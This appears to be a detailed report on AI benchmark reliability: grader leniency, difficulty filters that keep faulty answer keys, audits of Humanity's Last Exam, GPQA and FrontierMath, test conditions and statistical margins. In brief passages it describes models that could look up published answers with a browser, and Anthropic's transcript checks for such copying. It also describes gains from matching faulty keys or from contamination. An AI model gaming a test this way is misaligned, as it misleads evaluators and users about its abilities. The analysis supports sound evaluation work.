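| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |

Gemini gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, while human graders gave it 47.0%. Gemini also scored itself too high, but it overscored Claude by more, so the main problem here was leniency rather than self-preference. All the judges scored GPT-5.4 fairly accurately, because almost all of its proofs were correct and there were few errors to miss. A lenient judge therefore inflates the scores of middling models the most, which makes them look closer to the best models than they are.

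The jury was within a point of the final scores for all three models. This is encouraging, but the human reviewers were not fully independent, because they could read the jury's explanations. For the two geometry problems, where many proofs contained pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found all the errors, so any error the jury missed could have gone uncorrected.

Human grades can vary too. On the 2025 USAMO, Petrov and colleagues report that o3 earned an average of 22% of the points, while Luong and colleagues report 52%. Both teams used human experts as graders, but they graded different attempts, and their prompts and grading strictness may also have differed.

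One way to avoid the argument over graders is to have the model write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But this also tests how well the model can write Lean. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 could prove only 17% of 41 research-level statements in Lean, though some of the proofs might have needed thousands of lines of code.

### Problems chosen because models failed them

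When the leading models began to get nearly everything right on ordinary final-answer contests, the MathArena team looked for harder problems. They collected candidates from contests held in 2025, turning some proof problems into final-answer ones, and gave Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 four attempts at each. The 12 problems that none of the 16 attempts solved became a benchmark called Apex. The Apex Shortlist contains 48 of the problems that were solved at least once.

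A rule like this, called a difficulty filter, also selects for problems that contain mistakes. Suppose a team starts with 1,000 problems, and 20 of them have an error that makes them impossible to answer correctly. If the models fail on all 20 and on 2% of the others, about 40 problems pass the filter, and half of those are faulty. Something similar happened with Apex, which had 24 problems at a late stage and lost half of them after closer checking.

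The filter also makes some comparisons unfair. GPT-5 and the other three models score near zero on Apex because the team chose problems those models had failed, so a later model can beat them there without being better in general. Failing four times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

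Apex was hard for models when the team chose its problems in August 2025, but by the following spring GPT-5.5 was scoring 80% on it and 94% on the Shortlist.

### Why small contests cannot rank models

*Beyond Benchmarks* warns that its proof contests can track the field's progress but can't reliably compare one model with another, because six to twelve problems are too few. Proofs also tend to earn nearly all the marks or nearly none. In the simplified scale for IMO-Bench, a correct proof gets 7 points, one with minor errors gets 6, and a mostly wrong one gets at most 1. One model can therefore score about 15 percentage points higher than another on a six-problem contest by finding a single idea that the other misses.

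Suppose two models are equally good, so each has an even chance of doing better on any given problem. In a six-problem contest, one of them will do better on at least five of the problems about 22% of the time. In a twelve-problem contest, one will do better on nine or more about 15% of the time. Extra attempts at the same problems don't remove this luck.

Petrov and colleagues tested models on the 2025 USAMO. Their statistical analysis separated a top group of four models from most of the others, but it couldn't rank the models within either group. DeepSeek-R1's May version averaged 12.6 points and o4-mini averaged 8.0, and even that difference could have been due to chance.

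Final-answer contests have more problems, and researchers can combine them. Balunovic and colleagues pooled 130 problems from four 2025 contests and could distinguish GPT-5 (91%) from Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%) but not from Grok 4 (90%). Models that ranked high on one contest tended to rank high on the others. But these contests have since become too easy for the best models. Doroshenko reports that Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on AIME 2026 with 100%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 99.2%. Each model attempted each of the 30 problems four times, so the two scores differ by one answer in 120.

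Contests hard enough to challenge the best models have too few problems to rank them reliably, and the contests with more problems are too easy. Several systems now score 42 out of 42 on the IMO, so even that contest can't be used to rank them. In response, MathArena added ArXivMath, a benchmark of final-answer problems taken each month from new research papers. On the 49 problems from June 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7%.

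That gap equals about two problems. Anthropic tested its own model, while MathArena tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored higher in Anthropic's testing than in MathArena's, so part of the gap may come from how each ran the test.

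## Testing with expert question sets and checking their answer keys

Expert question sets have far more questions than proof contests, so luck affects their scores much less. The most widely used version of GPQA has 198 questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500. Their main weakness is that errors in the answer key can go unnoticed. A question about an obscure enzyme may have had only two or three careful readers, including its writer, whereas hundreds of contestants and coaches work through an olympiad problem within days, and one of them would soon notice a mistake in the official answer.

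### How specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, organised the exam. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. Every question had to have a single answer that was easy to check and hard to find with a quick web search.

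Software first tested the difficulty of each contributor's question by giving it to several leading models. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then read the questions, suggested improvements and scored them. The organisers and reviewers chose the final set from those that scored well, and 2,500 of these became the public exam.

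The reviewers did not have to check the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes, and concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines. This was understandable with 13,000 questions to review, but five minutes is rarely enough to check a calculation in quantum chemistry. For many of the hardest questions, the accuracy of the answer key therefore depended largely on the person who wrote the question.

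### What the scores meant at first, and what they mean now

In early tests, GPT-4o scored only 2.7% and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 8.0%. Both models had been used to filter the questions, so they were retested on ones they had already failed. They scored above zero partly because a model's answers change from one run to the next. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and blind guessing on those alone would earn up to 5% of the total. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not good evidence of progress.

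They also say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, along with knowledge of current science, but would not be enough to show that a model can do research on its own. A researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking and often can't know whether an answer exists, while every question in the exam is supposed to have one.

Scores have since risen considerably. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These models could use tools, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the early ones.

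Refusals can account for part of a low score. Some of Anthropic's models have safeguards that block questions on sensitive topics in biology and cybersecurity, and a graduate-level biology question can trigger them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and still scored 53%, a record at the time.

The effect on GPQA was much larger. Vals AI, an independent testing company, first had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused, and together the two models scored 93.18%. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures instead, the score was 55.56%, a difference equivalent to about 74 of the 198 questions. We can learn almost nothing from the lower figure about how much science Claude Fable 5 knows, but a chemist who wants to use the model would need to know about the refusals.

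### How a difficulty filter collects wrong answers

A difficulty filter lets through faulty questions along with hard ones, as the Apex problems showed. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose specialists submit 10,000 questions and 5% have wrong answer keys. The models match the key on 80% of the questions with right keys and on 2% of those with wrong keys, where they happen to make the same mistake as the author.

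| | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 9,500 | 500 |
| Models match the key, so the filter rejects the question | 7,600 | 10 |
| Question passes the filter | 1,900 | 490 |

Of the 2,390 questions that pass, 490 have wrong keys, which is about 20%. The filter has quadrupled the error rate although nobody became any more careless. In general, if a share w of the submissions have wrong keys, and the models match right keys at a rate p and wrong keys at a rate q, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

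w(1 − q) / [w(1 − q) + (1 − w)(1 − p)].

The share of wrong keys rises as the filtering models improve. If the models in the example could answer 95% of the sound questions, only 475 of those would pass the filter, and just over half of the resulting exam would have wrong keys. A team that filters a new exam with today's best models therefore needs much more careful human checking than a team did in 2024.

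Human review helps, but even if reviewers in the original example found half of the wrong keys and rejected no sound questions, about 11% of the exam's answer keys would still be wrong. Ambiguous questions can get through in the same way, since the models may all choose a sensible reading that the author didn't intend.

Results from ordinary exams fit this explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, gave several models 73 multiple-choice questions from existing statistics exams. The researchers checked the original exam materials for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One key had put two sampling methods in the wrong order. A strict difficulty filter would probably have kept these two questions and removed most of the sound ones.

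### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It combined human review with AI tools that searched the published literature. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

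That is a very high error rate for an answer key, but it applies to only part of the exam. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up roughly 18% of the questions, and mathematics about 41%. If the answers in every other subject were correct, a 29% error rate in those three fields would mean that about 5% of the answers in the whole exam were wrong.

The organisers ran their own review and got lower figures. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answer on 15.4% of the public questions and on about 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. When one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question, the rate on this subset rose to 25%, not far from FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the difference may therefore come from how many experts have to object before an answer counts as doubtful.

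Neither rule gives an exact count of wrong keys. A single reviewer may object because they don't know an old paper that supports the answer, and several reviewers may accept a wrong answer because they all learned the same outdated fact.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough audit so far, *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, so they were correcting an exam used to compare their employer's models with competitors' models. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models attempted each question eight times, and questions that strong models kept failing could go back to the experts. The team's own specialists then made the final decision.

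Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections and the specialists chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are "uncertain", meaning the team couldn't establish whether they were sound.

Almost three-quarters of the exam's questions were either revised or left uncertain, but not all of them are known to have wrong answers. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Many of the uncertain questions come from fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the team found answers hard to verify and did not try to correct the questions.

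Some of the answers in the key were plainly wrong. One question described a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the nerve starts in the midbrain. Another question asked for a formula that holds for spaces of any dimension n. The key's formula gave wrong values even for small n, where the experts could list every case. The correct formula was n(n + 1)/2.

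Other corrections depend on how one reads the question. One was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A small "draft" model proposes each token, and the main model accepts it with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give to that token. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, so the formula gives exactly 1. The original key said it would be less than 1, because the two parts use different arithmetic routines and round their numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 1. That is right in theory, but the author also had a point, since rounding differences of this kind really do change the output of language models. The question should have said whether it was about the algorithm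 or the hardware.

### How much the corrections changed the scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and corrected versions of the exam, leaving out questions with images. They ran each model five times on every question and averaged the results. The last two columns of the table cover only the items whose question or answer they had changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
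|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The team summarises the gain on the whole exam as 7 to 10 percentage points, although DeepSeek gained 11.5. The models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better after the corrections.

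We can use the table to estimate what share of the questions had a fault that could affect scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the whole exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the exam. The figure is nearly the same for most of the other models. It is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but it includes questions with confusing notation or missing information whose original answers may have been right.

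All the models in the table did better on the corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. DeepSeek scored 47.5% on the corrected questions and 36.4% overall. We would expect this if many of the faulty questions had passed the difficulty filter because their answer keys were wrong. Once corrected, those questions would be easier than the ones that passed because they were hard.

Models suggested some of the repairs, so scores may also have risen because the experts leaned towards answers that models tend to give. This bias would raise the scores of all models whether or not the new answers were right. The experts could reject any suggestion, so this bias probably doesn't explain most of a 30-point gain, but the size of its effect is unknown.

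The ranking of the models hardly changed, but some of the gaps between them did. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The corrections don't obviously favour Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained less than most of its competitors. This evidence is limited, though, because the original scores listed for Qwen and Claude Opus 4.5 are identical on both the whole exam and the changed questions, so one of the two rows may contain a copying mistake.

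### How wrong keys limit a score

If 20% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 80%. *Jais 3* cites ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam whose developers say that wrong keys limit the achievable score to about 96%.

Real models sometimes match a wrong key, so the limit isn't strict. If a share w of the keys are wrong, the expected score is

S = (1 − w)a + wb,

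where a is the model's accuracy on questions with right keys and b is how often it gives the wrong answer that the key expects. A model may do this because it shares the author's misconception, because it guesses what the author must have meant, or because it saw the key in its training data.

When scores are low, wrong keys matter little. A model that gets 10% of the questions with correct keys right would score about 8% on an exam with 20% wrong keys, and either number shows that the exam is very hard for it. Among high-scoring models, wrong keys can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches 2% of the wrong keys, while model B gets 92% right and matches 20% of the wrong keys. With 20% of keys wrong, A scores 76.4% and B scores 77.6%, so B ranks higher even though A does better on the correctly keyed questions.

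Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is high enough for errors in the answer key to matter. If every answer in the key were right, the model would be getting about 26% of the questions wrong. If the 15.4% of answers that experts disputed were all wrong and the model never matched them, its accuracy on the sound questions would be 74.2 / 84.6, or about 88%. If 26% of the questions were faulty and the model matched the key on a fifth of those (roughly Claude Opus 4.6's rate on the changed questions), its accuracy on the rest would be about 93%.

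The same published score is therefore consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 7% to 26%. None of these rates was measured, and the real one also depends on how Anthropic's grader treated unusual answers. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know whether the rate is closer to 7% or 26%, but can't work that out from the score.

### GPQA, where experts answered the questions first

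GPQA tested its questions on people to select those that experts could answer but a clever outsider with a search engine could not. A specialist wrote each question, and two others in the same field tried to answer it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried, with full access to the internet. These non-specialists got 34% right, according to LabIndex, a website that describes benchmarks. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

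One of the researchers who built GPQA discussed its error rate in a blog post hosted by New York University. Across the full collection, the experts who checked the questions gave the answer in the key 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions could have been faulty. When the team read the experts' comments, they found that in 25% of these disagreements the expert had explained their own mistake. Counting these as agreements adds about 9 percentage points, which raises the share of questions with expert agreement to 74%.

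GPQA Diamond, the version that most developers use, is cleaner. It includes a question only if both checking experts gave the keyed answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. A wrong key therefore makes a question less likely to be included, whereas it makes a question more likely to pass the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, which requires that models fail it.

Some errors still get through, because experts can agree with a key for the wrong reasons. One physics question referred to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, but these operators describe a process that changes a state, not the state itself. One of the operators was also wrong by a numerical factor. The first expert who checked the question said they liked it a lot, and an expert could still find the intended option by ruling out the others.

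This kind of checking is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting the researcher's own salary. The post gives a rough breakdown of the two hours needed for each question, at nearly $100 an hour: 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of two expert checks, and 20 minutes for each of three attempts by non-specialists. At that price, checking the 13,000 questions that passed the filter for Humanity's Last Exam would have cost around $2.5 million.

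Models now score high enough that the remaining errors matter. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% as of September 2026, then GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The top two differ by half a question. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 95.45% means nine wrong answers out of 198, and 96.3% means about seven. LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that 5 to 10% of the Diamond questions are invalid, or about 10 to 20 questions. The best models are therefore marked wrong on fewer questions than the estimated number of invalid ones. Either the estimate is too high or the models give the keyed answer to some of the invalid questions.

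The NYU post argues that once models pass the limit set by faulty questions, further gains come increasingly from predicting the mistakes that question writers make. Contamination could have the same effect, since the questions have been public for years. So a rise from 95% to 97% would not show that a model had become more dependable at science, because it might only have become better at guessing what the writer of a faulty question meant.

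Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as clearly saturated and the approach behind it as obsolete. That approach was to write plain-text questions that are quick to answer, easy to grade, and easier for human experts than for models. Epoch AI suggests dropping one of these requirements at a time, for example by using images or much longer tasks. It warns that such tests take more time and money to build.

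### FrontierMath and the problem of private answer keys

Anyone can download Humanity's Last Exam, so FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit it without the organisers' help. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, lets outsiders read models' full answers for only 10 public questions, so outside mathematicians have no way to check the others for errors.

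Epoch AI audited its FrontierMath benchmark and corrected errors in 42% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4, its four difficulty levels, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models scored higher on the corrected version, but their rankings stayed broadly similar.

Some of the corrections may only have clarified a problem's wording, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%. That is still a remarkably high share of corrections for problems that professional mathematicians wrote and a specialist organisation maintained, and keeping the problems secret didn't prevent mistakes either. We don't know how the error rate compares with that of Humanity's Last Exam, since the two audits may have counted different things.

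Epoch AI deserves credit for finding and publishing the errors in its own question set. It also tested a selection of older models on the corrected version, version 2, so readers can compare old and new models fairly. Comparing a new model's score on version 2 with an old model's score on version 1 would count the effect of the corrections as progress by the model.

Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes another of the organization's benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of real research problems that nobody has solved. These problems have no reference answers that could be wrong, but someone still has to check the model's answers. This kind of benchmark is also a poor measure of ordinary reliability, because one solution after thousands of failed attempts would count as a major success.

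### Checking a key before relying on a score

The easiest check, from *Beyond Accuracy*, is to review every question that nearly all the models got wrong. If the models also agree with one another on a different answer, the key is especially suspect. But this check misses wrong keys that the models happen to match, as could happen when all the models share the question author's misconception. The corrections therefore almost always raise scores.

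An auditor can avoid that bias by picking questions at random, without looking at how the models did, and having experts check them. If 15 out of 100 sampled questions are faulty, the error rate for the whole exam is probably between about 8% and 22%. That range is too wide to correct a score exactly, but it shows that a difference between 88% and 91% may mean very little.

The experts should answer each question before they see the key, as GPQA's experts did. A reviewer who sees a confident solution first can easily accept it without checking it, especially if they have only five minutes. Having at least two experts makes it easier to tell a wrong key from a reviewer's mistake.

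Model judges can do some of this work on larger collections. *Jais 3* describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets in which several judges checked the question, the options and the keyed answer for faults. Wrong keys were the most common problem. For about half of the questions the team removed, at least two judges marked the keyed answer as incorrect. An audit like this also needs human checks, because judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the models they help test.

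After an audit, the corrected benchmark needs a new version number, and older models need to be scored again. *Jais 3* notes that Terminal-Bench, which tests models on computer tasks they carry out by typing commands, revised 28 of its 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1. The same model could score several points higher on the newer version.

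## Setting the conditions and the margin of error

Even with a sound answer key, a model's score depends on how the tester runs the model. One tester may allow a few seconds, no tools and a single try, while another allows an hour, a web browser and 32 tries. A test under generous conditions measures peak performance, so someone who uses the model under ordinary conditions shouldn't expect the same results. Luck also affects the score, and a tester can estimate the size of this effect but can't remove it.

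### Conditions that raise a score

The reasoning budget is the amount of working a model may write before it answers. Many developers let users choose a level of effort, and the best scores tend to come from the highest one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on an index that combines several benchmarks. At the max setting, the model took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, the highest cost of any model listed, and it wrote almost four times as much as the median model. A company that runs it on a lower setting to give customers quick replies can't assume it will do as well.

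Spending more doesn't always raise scores much. When Balunovic and colleagues ran models on four final-answer contests, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% at $4.83 per contest, and Grok 4 Fast averaged 90.6% at $0.18.

Tools can make a larger difference. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools. According to an online summary of the company's results, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of almost 200 questions out of 2,500, which is far too many to be luck. With tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also keep working for up to 3 million tokens, while software condensed its earlier text every 50,000 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore have come from working longer rather than from the tools.

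The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, so a model with a browser might find the answers. Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript for signs of copying, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. This is a reasonable precaution, but a blocklist misses any page its makers don't know about. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the exam under "agentic search". The label fits, because with a browser the exam tests how well the model finds and judges information as well as what it knows.

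Many public rankings don't make these differences clear. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says other rankings often mix scores on the full exam with scores on only the questions without images. Someone who compared Mythos Preview's score with tools to an older model's score without them could mistake the eight points added by tools for progress between models.

Safeguards can also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks in its place, mostly science questions, so the published score reflects both models. The Claude Fable 5.1 card covers two versions of one model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic notes which one it used for each test. Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards, so its results give a better idea of peak ability, while those of Fable 5.1 are closer to what ordinary users get.

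A scaffold can also raise a score, but the gain may not carry over to another model. The scaffold that helped a DeepSeek model reach 86% on the Putnam did poorly when the MathArena team used it with Gemini 3 Flash. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares that scaffold with three others on hard contest and research problems. The best was recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines its earlier solutions into new ones. This scaffold's results kept improving as the team gave it more compute.

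### Many attempts, one answer

On final-answer problems, a tester can ask a model the same question many times and keep the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. With 25 attempts, the right answer wins the vote about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 15%. Voting makes the model's answer more consistent in both cases, but in the second case that answer is usually wrong.

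Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win without a majority. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that the length of an answer could also help identify the right one. In their tests of small models, longer answers were more likely to be wrong, even when the model had not reached its length limit.

Proofs vary too much for a majority vote, so a tester using many attempts has to select the best one. The result depends heavily on who selects. If a model has an independent 20% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 32 attempts will almost certainly include a correct proof (1 − 0.8³² = 99.9%). A perfect judge would find it, but someone picking at random would be right only 20% of the time. A user therefore needs a judge as good as the tester's to get the same benefit from 32 attempts.

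A developer can also select results after the test, by running a model several times and publishing the best run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 4.8 points. If such runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten would usually be around 36%. FastCuRL, which other researchers made by training the same model further, averaged 36.3%. A developer could therefore report a gain about as large as FastCuRL's by publishing the best of ten runs, without improving the model.

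### Setups that understate a model

A tester can also lower a model's score by accident. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes several cases, including one on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. MathArena at first let each model use its tools 20 times per problem, which was plenty for the models of September 2025. A few months later, a user warned that the test was probably underestimating some open models. The team found that these models often came close to the limit, and when it raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

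The original test was fair in that every model had the same limit, but it measured whether a model could solve a problem within 20 tool calls, a limit that few real users would set.

Much smaller details also lowered scores. The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too soon, so it failed some fairly easy problems while solving harder ones. Some companies that hosted OpenAI's GPT-OSS models ignored the effort setting and ran them at medium. The servers for GLM, a Chinese model, dropped requests after several idle minutes, so the model failed on problems that needed long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 kept running out of space on the Apex Shortlist until the team switched on an outdated setting that the software warned against using.

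Even the choice of testing software can change a model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the model S1.1-7B on AIME 2024 in two common testing programs, keeping the other settings the same. It scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, while a second model scored 26.6% in both.

MathArena guards against errors mainly by reproducing the developer's published scores before releasing its own. It found the problem with GPT-OSS this way. The check is less useful when a fault affects only some tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, matched its published score on AIME 2026, and the fault appeared only on harder problems. Some of the errors the team describes were on its public leaderboard for a time.

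Someone measuring peak performance should remove faults like these, but the faults are also a warning to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. A customer who sent long problems through the same GLM servers would have had the same failures, probably without knowing why.

### Comparing models with human contestants

In July 2025, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, argued on Mastodon that what AI can do varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report the results. His example was the IMO, where students work with pen and paper and cannot talk to one another or to their team leader, who is often a professional mathematician.

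AI systems have often worked under different rules from the students. For Google's 2024 entry, people translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand, according to an account that Willison quotes. This was an advantage because a student who misreads a problem can lose all the marks for it. The system also had far more time than the students.

Giving a model the students' time limit doesn't make the conditions equal, because a company can run thousands of copies of it in that time. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares selecting the best of many solutions to letting several students work separately and submit only their best answer. Human scores would probably rise too if contestants could do that. The article also quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying the organisation couldn't validate the companies'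 methods or how much computing they used.

Balunovic and colleagues made a fairer comparison by averaging all four attempts at each problem and comparing the results with those of the top 1% of students. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT, while the students scored 84.4% and 66.8%. The averages include GPT-5's bad attempts, so selection doesn't explain its lead, but the students had a time limit.

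A firm that wants to use a model has more reason to care about cost than about fairness to the students. If a result took thousands of parallel attempts, the firm needs to know whether it can afford them and who would choose among the answers.

### The margin of error

Suppose a model solves 27 of 30 problems. Its score is 90%, but on another 30 problems of the same kind it might solve 25 or 29. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the model's true success rate through luck alone. For a test with right-or-wrong answers it is

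SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n is the number of problems. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 11 points on either side. This is a 95% interval: if testers calculated one for each of many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The interval in this example runs from 79% to 101%, but a score cannot exceed 100%. The formula is an approximation that works badly for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better in these cases, runs from 74% to 97%.

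The simple formula fails at a perfect score, where it gives a standard error of zero. A model that solves 90% of AIME problems would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten on similar problems.

On a six-problem contest such as the IMO, each problem is worth 16.7 points out of 100, so the choice of problems can decide the result. Five of the 2025 IMO problems were already within reach of AI systems, but Epoch AI points out that the other was much harder than anything they had solved. A slightly improved system and a greatly improved one could therefore both have solved exactly five.

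Humanity's Last Exam has so many questions that the standard error of a score is only about one point. That can make the score look more precise than it is, because the standard error reflects only chance in which questions were selected, and not wrong answer keys, contamination or a badly chosen prompt.

### Luck with problems and luck with attempts

Chance enters a score in two ways. A contest may happen to include problems that suit a model, and the model may happen to do well on a particular attempt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If a model makes K attempts at each of n problems, then

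SE² = (V_problems + V_attempts / K) / n.

V_problems measures how much the model's chance of success differs from problem to problem, and V_attempts measures how much its results on the same problem vary between attempts. More attempts per problem shrink only the term V_attempts / K, while more problems shrink the whole expression.

When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scores 28.7% on a single run of AIME 2024, the simple formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points, which includes luck in both the attempts and the choice of problems. Scores across the ten runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which comes from the attempts. The problems must therefore contribute about √(8.3² − 4.8²), or 6.7 points.

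Averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from variation between attempts to 4.8 / √10, or 1.5 points, but the standard error from the choice of problems stays at 6.7 points. We can be fairly sure that the model's average on these 30 problems is between 26% and 32%. For similar problems in general, the range is about 15% to 42%.

Testers often skip even the repeated runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* notes that most published comparisons on AIME 2025 used a single run, and that two sets of five runs can still give different results. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a test this small. Repeating runs helps compare models on the same problems, but it doesn't show how well they would do on the next contest.

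FastCuRL beat the model it was built from by 7.6 points on AIME 2024, averaged over ten runs, but by only 4.7 points on AIME 2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. DeepScaleR, another model with extra training, gained 8.3 points on the first contest and 8.0 on the second. Testing on the second contest gave much better evidence of whether the improvements were real than more runs on the first could have.

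Miller works out an example in which problems of every difficulty are equally common. Making two attempts at each problem instead of one reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four attempts halve it. More attempts can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, so trying 90 problems once each is at least as precise as trying 30 problems any number of times.

Testers also disagree about how to count repeated attempts. MathArena counts four attempts at 30 problems as n = 120 in the simple formula, which reduces the margin for a score of 90% from about 11 points to about 5. Miller considers this pooling a mistake, because four answers to the same problem are not independent. If a model always solves the same 27 problems and always fails the other three, running the test four times halves the margin without adding any information about how the model would do on other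 problems.

MathArena tested its formula with simulations, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. The simulations kept the problems fixed, so the "true value" was the model's average on those same problems. MathArena's margin is therefore suitable for results on one contest, but people who rely on a model will give it new problems, so they need the wider margin.

Related questions cause a similar problem. MGSM has 250 school-level problems, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 questions are not 2,500 independent pieces of evidence. When Miller took this into account for one of Anthropic's models, the standard error almost doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

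Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make results vary less, unless people will use the model at that setting. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another. At temperature zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated attempts will then agree, but scores will differ more between questions, and the average score may also change.

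### Comparing two models

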